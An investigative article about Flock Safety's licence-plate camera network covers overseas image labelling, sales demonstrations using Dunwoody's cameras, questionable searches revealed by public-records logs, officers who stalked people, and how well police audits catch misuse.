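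Workers sorted vehicles by colour, make and model, typed out licence plates, and labelled audio clips of car crashes, according to *AI Surveillance Startup Caught Using Sweatshop Workers to Monitor US Residents* (Wilkins, 2025). 404 Media noted that Flock's software also detects people and their clothes, which it could learn only from labelled examples. A Flock patent mentions detecting race too, but companies patent many features they never build, so the patent is not evidence that labellers marked anyone's race.

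Technology companies often send labelling work abroad because it costs less. Pictures from licence-plate cameras may be more sensitive than most, because they can show where someone was and drivers cannot opt out of being photographed. However, a labeller who sees one picture learns far less than an officer who can search the whole network. Screenshots in the training documents showed plates from New York, Florida, New Jersey, Michigan and California, though it is unclear where all the footage came from.

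The labelling appears to conflict with Flock Safety's promise to train its software on anonymised data. Its 2025 licence defined this as data from which nobody can identify a person, even indirectly. But a worker who types out a plate has to be able to read it, and a plate can be traced to its registered owner. If the pictures came from customers on those terms, Flock had not anonymised them by its own definition. Its best reply would be that reading plates is part of the service, and that the licence lets it use customers' data and hire other companies to provide that service.

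### Sales demonstrations in Dunwoody

Flock's software also lets private organisations connect their cameras to a police department's system. In Dunwoody, the Atlanta suburb that had delayed its Flock contract, a Jewish community centre shared its cameras with the police this way. The police system labelled the centre's network "Do Not Share".

Jason Hunyar, a resident, obtained the city's event log through a public-records request. The log lists actions such as opening a camera or changing a setting. His *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* showed that Flock sales employees had opened the centre's cameras. ACPC's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026) confirmed from the records that a business development manager viewed cameras in a gym and at a pool on 23 July 2025, and that a vice president viewed one in the gymnastics room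 on 30 September.

By Hunyar's count, the vice president had viewed live or recorded footage from Dunwoody's network 185 times since the start of 2025. Hunyar's later article, *Welcome to Dunwoody’s Virtual Human Zoo*, reported a total of more than 1,000 viewings by Flock employees between 2023 and April 2026.

Hunyar accused the employees of spying on children, which goes beyond his evidence. The log records when someone opens a camera but not when they close it. After the manager opened the pool camera, the log shows no other activity on his account for three and a half hours, so he could have watched for ten seconds or the whole time. He had opened four cameras in under a minute, which is consistent with a quick demonstration. Mayor Lynn Deutsch told the council that Flock had used the network for a possible sales call with another police agency. If so, that agency's officers probably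 saw the footage too.

### Whose permission Flock had

Flock said that Dunwoody belonged to a "demo partner program", whose member cities had authorised selected Flock employees to demonstrate new products. According to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*, a spokesperson said, "No one is spying on children in parks". Thomas also wrote that the employees had the city's explicit permission.

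The mayor's account supports this. She said the city's previous agreement had let Flock use its cameras for demonstrations, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). But when Hunyar asked the city for its demo partner agreement, officials found none. Both could be right if the permission was part of the general contract rather than a separate document. Deutsch also said the viewing left her "concerned and perplexed", which suggests that the city's leaders had not understood what they were allowing.

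The city gave permission, but Flock has not shown that the centre also agreed to sales demonstrations. Thomas wrote that police can view private cameras only if the owner allows it, and Hunyar says the centre had shared its cameras only for emergencies. Flock sent the centre a letter of apology.

Thomas's argument for testing in real conditions explains why engineers need varied pictures, but not why employees used a camera in a gymnastics room for a sales call. A camera in a shop's car park would have shown another department how sharing works just as well. Flock has since accepted this and told employees to give demonstrations in more public places. Thomas also wrote that the centre's camera "was only viewed once", although the records list viewings there on at least two days. Flock said on its FAQ page that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", which was untrue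 in Dunwoody.

### A police department that did not exist

Hunyar's requests also turned up searches by "Flock City PD", a police department that Flock had invented. Koebler (2026) reported in *Flock City PD* that this and other company accounts had searched real cameras in Dunwoody, Bryan, Texas, and several places he could not identify. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counted about 294 searches of Dunwoody's network by Flock City PD in 2025, with some in every month. Its total for all accounts linked to Flock that year was more than 1,000. Hunyar's figure is just over 400, so the two counts probably cover different accounts.

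The accounts used Flock's free-form tool to search for crowds, people in masks, a man holding a rifle, a "coexist" bumper sticker, a Trump sticker and a "vehicle a pretty girl would drive". According to the log, the system blocked the "pretty girl" search and a search for a person with a Star of David. When the user looked for a Star of David on a vehicle, the system displayed a warning, then allowed the search.

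Flock told Koebler that employees had run some of these searches to show officers what they should not look for and to demonstrate the safeguards. This is convincing for the blocked searches, since demonstrating a block requires a search that the system will refuse. It is less convincing for the searches for crowds and people holding signs, which police might want to find. 404 Media had earlier reported that Flock taught police how to monitor the "No Kings" protests.

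The safeguard was also weaker than part of the company's description of it. Thomas had written in April that test searches for terms such as "Star of David" should return no results. In the same post, he also wrote that searches touching on First Amendment rights bring up a warning, and that the system reports the user to a superior if they continue. The log fits the second description better, although the superior could only have been someone at Flock because the police department was invented.

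Flock did not need real cameras to demonstrate a blocked search, because the system can reject the search terms without examining any pictures. The company now says that Flock City PD no longer searches real cameras and that police agencies cannot share their cameras with it.

### What Dunwoody renewed

The council had twice put off its decision, in February and March 2026. On 13 April, about a week after Hunyar sent the council his findings, it voted unanimously for a new 12-month agreement with Flock. It also approved $15,000 for emergency-call software and $200,000 for drones. ACPC reported that 13 of the 15 residents who spoke were against Flock. The one clear supporter, a former mayor, called it "a good system in principle".

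The city won some changes. Deutsch said the new agreement no longer allowed demonstrations, and council member John Heneghan said he knew of no other city that had pushed back as hard. Flock's *Master Services Agreement* with Dunwoody differs from the company's 2025 licence mainly in what Flock may do with the data.

| | Flock's 2025 licence | Dunwoody's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the footage | The customer | The customer |
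| Training AI on customer data | Allowed once anonymised, with no end date | Only with the city manager's written permission |
| Flock's other uses | Providing the service; dealing with legal demands, security, fraud, technical faults and emergencies | Providing the service; internal work to support and improve Flock's products |

The 2025 licence does not list sales demonstrations among these uses, so a city on those terms would have good grounds to object to one unless it had given separate permission.

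van Pelt, in *The Dunwoody Drone Deal*, argued that the new agreement would still allow what happened at the community centre. He pointed out that it does not forbid Flock to enter the city's account, and that supporting and improving products could describe a sales demonstration. But the clause restricts that use to "Flock's internal purposes", and showing footage to another police department is hardly internal. Flock would probably breach the agreement if it gave such a demonstration again, although its own engineers could still look at the footage.

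The ban on training has larger gaps. The city manager can lift it with an email. Under the agreement, ordering a new Flock service also counts as consent to "the foregoing use" of data in connection with that service, but it is unclear whether this includes training. The council approved an order for new software on the same night.

In addition, the ban covers only customer data, while the agreement gives Flock ownership of "outputs" and "results" its services generate. Van Pelt warned that these could include a plate number or vehicle description. The city could answer that its own data includes the "metadata" attached to each picture, which would naturally cover the plate number. A description such as "blue pickup with a roof rack" is harder to classify.

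The agreement also would not clearly keep overseas workers from seeing Dunwoody's footage if the city did allow training. It requires the city's own users to be in the United States when they log in. Flock has to store the data there, but a person in another country can view a picture without storing it.

Flock can lose customers over ownership disputes. According to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, Los Angeles police let their contract expire because of how the company handled ownership, though the two sides were still negotiating.

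### What a city can find out

Dunwoody already had the log that showed Flock's viewing, but the council learned of the entries only when a resident raised them. Flock's spokesperson argued that the company deserved credit for keeping such logs and letting the public request them. That is fair, because without the log the demonstrations would probably have stayed secret.

The log is less reliable as a check on Flock, because Flock's employees had owner-level access to the system. According to Hunyar, they had switched off multi-factor authentication for some users and stopped some users' searches from appearing in audits. He withheld the log because it contained personal information, so readers cannot check those entries. In August, Hunyar (2026) reported in *Flock VP Watched Recordings From A Playground Camera 38 Times* that several Flock employees no longer appeared in the city's current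 user records. An auditor who started from those records would not know they had ever had access.

Other cities would find it even harder to recognise these searches. Have I Been Flocked found that Flock employees had user accounts under Dunwoody's name, so their searches appeared in other departments' logs as Dunwoody's. Under the new agreement, Flock also masks case numbers and other sensitive details in network audit reports. This protects investigations but removes details that might show an outsider that a search was unrelated to any investigation.

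Labelling probably does not appear in a city's log, because the workers do not need to open the city's cameras. Flock tracked the work on a panel, but the public learned of it only because the company left the page unsecured.

In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the ACLU, Stanley and Yu (2026) argued that this problem goes beyond Flock. A company that builds and runs the software can give itself access that customers cannot see, and it can copy data without leaving a trace. They warned that a vendor could look up journalists, regulators or union organisers, or learn that police were investigating one of its own employees. They gave no example of a police vendor doing so, but noted that in 2014 an Uber executive had discussed researching reporters' private lives. Police officers have repeatedly misused their own databases, and there is little reason to expect that company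 employees would not be tempted to do the same.

Dunwoody now has one check on Flock that does not depend on the log. With written notice, the city may audit whether Flock is complying with the agreement's security and privacy terms and inspect relevant records. It could use this right to ask which employees and contractors had seen its footage. But Flock can limit the audit to what is necessary, and the city would still be relying on the company's own records.

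Stanley and Yu proposed encrypting police data with keys that only the department holds, so that the vendor could store the data but not view it. This would work well for body-camera video, which departments mostly need to keep safe. It would be much harder for plate readers, because Flock's servers could no longer read the plates or search the pictures. They suggested that departments run the plate-reading and search software on their own computers, but a search across thousands of agencies' cameras would then have to run on a computer at each agency.

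## Search logs released under public-records laws: immigration, abortion and searches for people

A search across thousands of agencies' cameras leaves an entry in each agency's search log. Most of those agencies are public bodies, so residents and reporters can request the logs under public-records laws, and one small town's log may include searches by police across the country. The released logs are the main public evidence of why police search Flock's network.

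### How to read a log

A Flock customer can produce a log of its own officers' searches and a "network audit" of outside agencies' searches that covered its cameras. A nationwide search covers every agency that has joined Flock's national lookup tool, and the same entry appears in each agency's audit. In May 2025, Cox and Koebler's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* used network audits from Washington State and Illinois to reveal one such search by a Texas sheriff's office.

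The entry below is invented, but real network audits contained fields like these until Flock removed some of them.

| Field | Made-up entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 March 2025, 22:41 | When the officer ran the search |
| Agency | Redhill County Sheriff, Texas | Where the account belongs, even if the officer was searching for someone else |
| User | D. Marsh | The owner of the login, who may not be the person who typed |
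| Plate | ABC 1234 | The car the officer wanted to find |
| Period | 12 February to 14 March | Thirty days of the car's past movements |
| Reach | 6,100 networks, 74,000 cameras | How much of the country the search covered |
| Reason | "ICE" | What the officer typed |
| Case number | Blank | No stated link to an investigation |

The entry does not show whether any camera had photographed the car. The same entry would appear in about 6,100 audits, so anyone who added up several towns' logs would count the search several times.

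A large number of searches for one town can mislead in a similar way. East Lansing Info's *Thousands of Weekly Searches Tap Into ELPD's Flock Data* found that outside agencies had searched the Michigan city's data tens of thousands of times in 30 days. One agency was a sheriff's office hundreds of miles away in the Upper Peninsula, whose officers were probably searching every camera open to them and had no particular interest in East Lansing.

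### How residents get the logs

State laws differ on whether police must release a search log, and departments often remove columns before releasing one. According to the website Have I Been Flocked, they may withhold plates, users' names, reasons and case numbers. But two towns may remove different columns from their records of the same search, so a researcher who compares the records can learn more than either town disclosed. The website collects released logs and lets people look up a plate, though by its own account the collection is incomplete.

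Bob Sklar, a vocal critic of local government in North Manchester, Indiana, found 63 searches for his plate, dating from December 2024 to the end of 2025. WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands* reports that Sklar had already asked local officials, and that the town acknowledged a police alert on his car but would not say who had placed it. The county sheriff claimed that all Flock data was exempt from disclosure. Reporters then confirmed dozens of the searches using logs from departments in other states.

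The searches covered between 11,235 and about 98,000 cameras. Officers gave Sklar's surname, "PATROL" and "Locate" as reasons. Nobody has charged him with a crime. The sheriff's office said its searches were meant to keep officers safe during traffic stops. That could justify a quick check on a car an officer had just pulled over, but it is a weaker explanation for the searches that went back 30 days. The logs gave Sklar evidence of the searches, but they cannot show whether officers targeted him for his criticism.

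### Searches for immigration enforcement

The log that first drew national attention came from the police department in Danville, Illinois. Researchers who asked to remain anonymous obtained it and shared it with reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for the federal government, as an informal favour to it, or for reasons that may have concerned immigration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, so its agents got the data by asking local officers.

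The log ran from 1 June 2024 to 5 May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. The searches therefore averaged about 12 a day. They were probably a tiny share of the total, since EFF's collection of logs contains 12 million searches from a period of similar length.

The figure of 4,000 could be too high, because "ice" is also slang for methamphetamine and ICE also investigates crimes such as smuggling. 404 Media reduced this uncertainty by asking police departments about their searches. The figure could also be too low, because an officer helping ICE could have typed "investigation", and a count based on stated reasons would miss that search. Mentions of ICE appeared under both the Biden and Trump administrations, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason took place after Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

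Illinois law prohibits using plate-reader data for immigration enforcement. But police in other states could search Danville's cameras, so they could get around the law even if the city's own officers obeyed it. The Barbed Wire (2025) examined the same data and found that several agencies in Texas had run immigration searches.

Similar searches took place elsewhere. 404 Media reported that police around the country had repeatedly searched cameras in California for ICE, which experts considered illegal under that state's law. A January log from Ball State University in Indiana showed searches by officers of Florida's wildlife commission, who were regularly running searches for ICE. Outside police could also search school districts' cameras. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), out-of-state officers searched them far more often than the districts did, and there was no evidence that the districts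 knew of the immigration searches.

These institutions had agreed to share camera data with other police, which gave federal agents indirect access. Once a city joins the national lookup tool, an officer in any other member agency can search the city's cameras on behalf of a federal agent. The city's log would then show only that officer's department.

Officials in Mountain View, California, found that more than 250 outside agencies had run an estimated 600,000 searches of the city's data without its permission. Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* attributed this to Flock's default sharing settings. As in East Lansing, most of the officers running these searches may not have been looking for anything in Mountain View, but the city had still lost control of who could search its records. It shut down all 30 of its cameras in February 2026.

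### The federal plate database

Federal agencies also get plate data in a way that may not appear in a city's search log. 404 Media's *Flock* series reported that the federal government had built a massive database of plate readings through an anti-drug programme, and that cities have to contribute to it. The White House's drug policy office runs the programme, High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, which sends federal money to regional task forces of local, state and federal officers.

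If the federal database keeps its own copies of plate readings, an agent can search them without using the city's Flock account, and the search would not appear in the city's log. A council that switched off national sharing after reading its log could therefore believe it had ended all federal access when it had ended only one form of it. Senator Wyden has asked for the programme's privacy review, which could show how long the copies are kept and who may search them.

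### The Texas abortion search

On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in the Johnson County Sheriff's Office, in Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Almost all abortions are illegal in Texas. Cox and Koebler found the search in the logs of two police departments in Washington and one in Illinois, both states where abortion is legal. The search covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks and went back a month.

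EFF later discovered that this was the second of two searches. The first covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks and went back one week. In the second, the sergeant searched nearly five times as many cameras and went back about four times as far.

Sheriff Adam King told Cox and Koebler that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. He said the search produced a couple of sightings in Dallas but did not lead deputies to her, and that they made contact with her two days later. Flock later said that police had looked for her "as a missing person, not as a suspect of a crime", and that Johnson County had never investigated her for a crime. It called some of the coverage purposefully misleading.

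The sheriff's own records contradict much of this account. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", and both searches carried that investigation's case number. The woman had taken the pills more than two weeks before her partner called the police. Deputies collected photographs and packaging from him as evidence of the abortion. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her, and learned that Texas law did not allow it.

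About a week after the searches, the woman came to the sheriff's office. Officers questioned her and read her text messages about the abortion before they learned that she had come to report a violent assault by the same partner. Prosecutors later charged him over the alleged assault.

The sergeant who ran the searches wrote his account on 5 June, after the story had become national news. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* quotes him as saying that the partner's call was "not making sense" and that he feared the woman and her children might be hurt. That fear was reasonable, given what she later alleged, and it may have been genuine. But his account differs from the sheriff's, in which worried relatives had asked for help, and none of the police reports mentions any concern from her family. The sergeant also did not explain why he had typed "had an abortion"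 if he was worried about violence.

Another officer produced his report with Draft One, an Axon tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio. It describes deputies discussing "the legal implications of the situation" and considering a civil lawsuit against the company that supplied the pill. Flock most recently replied that authorities had explicitly stated that the woman could not be charged. That is correct, but they knew this because they had asked whether she could be.

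The reason typed in the search log was a better guide to the case than the sheriff's public statements, but it was not conclusive, because a worried officer and one looking for a suspect could both have typed the same words. The incident report, a detective's affidavit and the case number were needed to show what the office had been investigating. The sheriff's office has refused to release its body-camera footage, which could show what deputies told the sergeant before he searched.

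### Searches for people, protests and ethnic groups

Some logged searches did not include a plate. 404 Media analysed search data and found that police had used Flock's free-form search tool at least hundreds of times to look for people. Officers searched for a "person on skateboard" and for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Other searches were for tattoos, sports shirts or signs of political affiliation, and some included the person's race.

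Hundreds of searches for people is a small number compared with the 12 million searches in EFF's collection, but it is a minimum. Searches for people usually cover fewer cameras than searches for cars, in some cases many hundreds at most, so they appear in fewer outside agencies' logs. Researchers who depend on released audits are therefore more likely to miss them. The log entries also don't show whether the software found the right person.

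Flock denies that anyone can search by race, but Jalopnik pointed out that an officer can still describe someone as brown, black or white. If a witness mentions a robber's skin colour, police could properly use it to look for that robber. Using the same words to find people to investigate would be much harder to defend, and a reader may not be able to tell from the log entry alone which the officer was doing.

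Some officers also entered ethnic labels in the reason field when searching for vehicles. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 using terms for Romani people, including an ethnic slur, often without mentioning any crime. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, where a federal officer had used a detective's login, ran two dozen of them. The department said the term did not reflect its values and promised to educate its staff. The entries suggest a more serious problem than offensive wording, because some officers apparently regarded a person's ethnicity as a sufficient reason to search.

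More than 50 agencies ran searches connected with protests, according to EFF's analysis of its 12 million logged searches. The stated reason was often just "protest". Some of these searches may have concerned a particular crime at a protest, such as an assault or a broken window, but someone reading the log cannot tell which ones from that single word.

### What the stated reason can prove

*The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, September 2026) presents EFF's findings on the joking and empty reasons officers gave for searches. *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026) reports that EFF found dozens of entries such as "LMAO", "Hehe" and "IDK". Thousands more gave only an uninformative word such as "investigation" or "test". An officer in Lake County, Indiana, typed "LMAO" before searching more than 19,000 cameras, and one in Oklahoma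 hit random keys and searched more than 83,000.

Vague entries matter more than the jokes that drew the headlines, because they are so common. In the log from Wauwatosa, Wisconsin, the Wisconsin Examiner counted nearly 20,000 searches whose only stated reason was "investigation", more than for any other term, and an auditor could not tell from that word what any of them was for.

A search may be proper even if the officer entered a silly reason for it. One officer wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone", and there may well have been a robbery. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, said that terms such as "f" and "freddy" belonged to investigations, some still active, and declined to explain them. That may be true, but outsiders have only the department's word for it.

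The reason an officer enters for a search can be misleading even when it is clear. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background", which would be a questionable use of a crime-fighting tool. The chief told EFF that this was a "poor choice of words". He said the background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order, and the search concerned that. An officer looking up a former partner could likewise type "homicide", and the log would look normal. The field shows only what the officer chose to write, so an auditor needs a case number and the case file behind it to learn why the officer searched.

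In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter to stop officers from entering impermissible reasons for a search, such as abortion in states that prohibit sharing data for that purpose. The ACLU replied that officers soon found they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. According to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, Flock does not log the searches it flags as problematic. If so, an officer could try a forbidden reason, then enter another, leaving no record of the first. Dunwoody's log did include blocked free-form searches, so the missing records may be only those of searches blocked by the filter on reasons.

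Flock later replaced the text box with a drop-down menu. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) dates the start of the change to late 2025, while Have I Been Flocked's *Disproportionate by Default* dates it to January 2026. A gradual introduction could explain the difference. Many officers select "other". The menu makes reasons easier to count and stops officers from typing jokes and slurs, but it also removes unguarded wording such as "had an abortion", which revealed the Texas search.

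The reason for a search matters partly because a search can reveal a lot. *Disproportionate by Default* calculated that, among requests in the site's database with a known period, the average request covered just over 18 days of a vehicle's movements.

### The fight over releasing the logs

Some police have responded to the publicity by recording less. 404 Media obtained documents instructing police to be "as vague as permissible" about why they use Flock. *Police Are Hiding Their Use of Flock Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a policy from Wapello County, Iowa, that instructs officers not to mention plate readers to a vehicle's occupants and to leave the cameras out of their reports "unless absolutely necessary". Brief entries can protect an active case, but if the police report omits the cameras, a driver may never learn of a search they could challenge in court.

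The case for keeping search logs secret became stronger when police released logs that identified millions of the plates they had searched for. 404 Media traced this to an error in how Flock redacted the records. An unredacted log can show a plate beside a word such as "homicide" or "drug trafficking". The driver may be a suspect, a witness, a victim or someone an officer mistook for another person. A suspect could learn of the investigation, and neighbours could wrongly suspect an innocent driver.

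Flock then took action against Have I Been Flocked, a site that had collected the files. Police departments had released the files themselves, and Flock's redaction error had exposed the plates, but the site made them much easier to search. It was still available when reporters looked into Sklar's case.

Flock has also exposed police searches without a records request. 404 Media reported that some of the plates officers searched for, and their reasons for searching, appeared in results on the search engines DuckDuckGo and Bing. Gadget Review explained that Flock had put these details in web addresses, which search engines index.

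Flock responded to the released logs by removing information from network audits. In a reply to a records request, quoted by Have I Been Flocked, a police department said that officers' names, plates and vehicle fingerprints disappeared on 11 December 2025. WDRB reported in August 2026 that names, plates and free-text reasons were gone as of earlier that summer. Flock may have removed the reasons later than the rest.

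Flock told WDRB that activists had used the logs to identify undercover officers and had published their contact details alongside information about active investigations. It said nearly 200 law enforcement leaders had complained. This is a good argument for hiding undercover officers' names and the plates in open cases, but a much weaker one for hiding every officer's name or the reasons given for searches in cases that closed long ago. The company also advised customers to leave the nationwide tool after public records exposed search activity, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. Leaving would let fewer outsiders search a city's cameras, but a questionable search would also appear in fewer logs.

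A less drastic change would replace each officer's name and each plate with a code that stays the same throughout the log. An auditor could then see that one officer had searched for one car 63 times without learning who the officer or the driver was. Drivers could also ask for the entries about their own plates, with a delay for open investigations.

Flock says the searching agency's own log still contains the removed details. To get them, Sklar would have to rely on the local officials who had already refused to tell him who was tracking his car. A Washington State resident who wanted to know the reason for a search like the one in Texas would have to ask the Texas sheriff.

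## Officers who misused searches, and what audits in Arkansas and South Carolina could see

Leaving each agency to explain its own searches works only if the agency checks on its officers. Three tallies of officers who abused plate readers circulated in 2026, ranging from 15 to 50 officers.

The lowest count of abuse came from Flock, which said it knew of 15 incidents. In April the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers, counted at least 18 officers who had used Flock to follow a partner, a former partner or someone they wanted to date, 404 Media reported. The firm worked from news reports and public records. TechSpot described the 18 as officers who had lost their jobs, been arrested or come under investigation, so the count left out anyone who got only a quiet warning.

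The Washington Post published a broader count in August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Its reporters searched police and court records and found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorised use. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases and rival products in the rest. In 26 cases, investigators said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In others the authorities had not named the target, so the number of stalking cases may be higher. Some of the cases came from the Institute for Justice's list, so the two counts overlap.

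Both are already out of date. The firm's running list, Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, had grown to about 90 cases by November, five times the April figure. Jarrett (2026) reports in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that the firm's wider tracker held 170 incidents in late August. That total includes drivers whom police stopped because a camera misread a plate, so it is not a count of dishonest officers.

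### Why the counts do not give a rate

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". Flock says it has 140,000 active users, so the Post's 50 officers make up about one in 2,800. That rate includes only officers who were caught. If departments catch one offender in ten, the real rate is one in 280.

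Nobody knows the share of misuse that audits catch, but several known cases suggest it is low. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran over 10,000 searches for a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. Another, in Haines City, Florida, allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times over 22 months. If searches on that scale can go on for so long, an officer who looks up an ex five times is unlikely to be caught.

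Other cases end before anyone records them. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes an officer in Orange City, Florida, who ran his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times and her parents' plates at least 39 times. A colleague in a nearby patrol car saw her car on his screen and told him to stop before he got into trouble, and he said he would. If he had stopped and the colleague had kept quiet, the case would probably not appear in any count.

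The totals also depend on where people look. Georgia has about 3 per cent of the country's population but 57 of the 170 incidents in the wider tracker. Flock cameras are unusually common there, misusing one is a specific crime, and many departments audited their officers this year. The national list probably also grew so fast because more people were checking, so its growth does not mean that misuse itself rose fivefold.

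Atlanta's police have come closer to measuring the problem. They audited 115,578 of their own searches from 2026 and flagged 0.07 per cent, or about 79, for further review, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). The actual rate of misuse could be lower or higher, because some of the flagged searches may prove innocent and an officer who typed a believable lie may have passed the audit. 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported that in mid-November the department expected to need up to 60 more days to investigate. It had also begun auditing every month.

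Flock is better placed than anyone to estimate misuse nationally, because it runs the system that logs every customer's searches. It could count the users who have searched for one plate more than 50 times without entering a case number. Some would have good explanations, but the result would be more informative than a count of officers arrested.

### What an audit can catch

An auditor usually starts with the department's search log for a month or a quarter. Sorting it by officer and plate makes repeated searches easy to see. The auditor can then compare the search times with the officer's shifts, look for a case number, and open the file to check whether the car is connected to the case. If it isn't, someone has to ask the officer why they searched for it.

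Flock's "audit assistance" feature automates the early part of this work. It scans for signs of possible misuse, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by an off-duty officer, and notifies a supervisor. Flock introduced it as an option in April 2026. About one in four agencies had switched it on by early August, shortly before the company made it compulsory.

A flag is only a starting point for a supervisor's review. In McDonough, Georgia, Flock flagged 32 searches and the department's audit found no violations, according to WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026). That is plausible, because a detective looking for a murder suspect may search for the same car every few hours. But the department was judging its own officers, and an outsider would need to see the explanations for the 32 searches to know how thorough the audit was.

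A missing case number is a useful warning only where officers normally enter one. DeFlock Joplin, a campaign group in Missouri, obtained its local police log and found that fewer than 3 per cent of searches were linked to a criminal case. An auditor there who looked for searches without a case number would flag nearly all of them. Stanley, of the ACLU, told the Post that requiring a number for every search would "make lying harder and detection easier", at least in departments that care enough to check.

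Many of the released logs are full of vague reasons, which cause the same problem. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice (2026) learned that the three most common reasons in the city's logs were "cj", "stolen" and "inv". An officer who wants to hide a personal search can enter one of these.

Audits can still catch careless officers. Three officers in Fayetteville, Georgia, lost their jobs after an audit found that they had allegedly looked up their own plates or those of people they knew, according to *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse* (Abusaid and Rolfes, 2026). A department can find officers' searches for their own plates by comparing its log with a list of its employees' cars, but it can't find searches for former partners this way because it has no list of their cars.

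### What an audit misses

Cases are hardest when the log entry looks normal or points to the wrong person. The first three cases below come from the Post and the Institute for Justice, and the last comes from DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026).

| Case | What the log would show | What else an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks | An acceptable reason | A call or report that matched the check |
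| An Indianapolis officer allegedly used another officer's login to follow his ex-wife | The other officer's name | Proof of who was at the keyboard |
| A San Jose officer allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser | A plate with no obvious link to the officer | Knowledge that the two men knew each other |
| A detective in Milton, Georgia, ran his wife's plate seven times, in what his lawyer calls a medical emergency | Several searches for one plate | Evidence of why he wanted to find her |

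Each of these officers came under investigation, so none had hidden their searches completely. The Indianapolis officer allegedly made more than 1,000 searches, enough to stand out under anyone's name. The Menasha case began when the woman complained to another police department. But an officer who made only a few searches under a false reason, and whose target never suspected it, would probably pass any audit based on the log alone.

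In Milton the searches were hard to judge, even once found, because a husband worried about his wife's health could have typed the same plate as often as one who wanted to control her. The city dismissed the detective. A strict rule against personal searches makes such a decision simpler, because the department does not have to prove a motive, but the department could also end up punishing someone who was honestly frightened. A safer rule would have the officer ask a colleague to run the search and record the emergency.

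### Little Rock and North Little Rock

According to the Institute for Justice, police in Little Rock, Arkansas, dismissed an officer in May 2026 after an audit found that he had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. The case suited an audit well, because nearly three searches a day for one person should stand out in any log sorted by plate.

One dismissal is little evidence of how thorough the audit was. Residents would also need to know how many searches the auditors read, how many they questioned, and what happened to the officers behind the other questioned searches. Atlanta published the first two figures, which a department can do without naming anyone or revealing an open case.

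North Little Rock, a separate city across the Arkansas River, dismissed a police sergeant in November for using its Flock system for personal reasons. DeFlock The USA's *Officer Fired for Misusing Flock Cameras* (2026), which cites the local television station THV11, says the details of what he did are not public. Residents therefore cannot tell how many searches he made, whether someone was in danger, or whether an audit, an automatic flag or a complaint started the investigation.

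DeFlock campaigns against the cameras, but it wrote that misuse is usually caught "because a system exists to catch it". The North Little Rock case does not support that conclusion. If a victim or a colleague reported the sergeant, the city's audits may have missed him.

### South Carolina's audits and Bluffton's outside searches

Audits have also led to officers being fired in South Carolina. WTMA's *2 South Carolina police officers fired for misusing Flock cameras* (2026) reported two such firings in July. In Greer, an internal audit led to the firing of a corporal who had allegedly monitored a subordinate he'd had a relationship with.

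Elsewhere in the state, in Oconee County, the dispute is over who checks the sheriff's audits. He reviews his own office's searches every month and says he is confident in them, but the county council has asked for the logs. He has acknowledged disciplining an employee for misuse early in the programme, but has not said who it was or what the search involved. FITSNews, a South Carolina news site, argued that an audit works only if supervisors know what to look for and someone outside the agency can verify the process. The sheriff has a fair reason for caution, since some of the searches may concern open investigations, but he could let an independent auditor read the logs in confidence.

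Bluffton has gone further than most towns to oversee police searches. It has installed about 50 plate readers since 2024. In papers submitted to the town, the Bluffton Police Department promised quarterly audits showing every search and who ran it. In September 2026 it added an AI system that reviews Flock searches and alerts supervisors to possible misuse, according to *S.C. Police Use AI to Detect Misuse of Flock Camera Searches* (2026). It has also promised a public transparency portal.

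DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) describes the reviewers as a civilian panel. In its own papers, the department says only that the police would conduct the audits. This matters because a civilian employee who answers to the police chief is less independent than a resident the council appoints.

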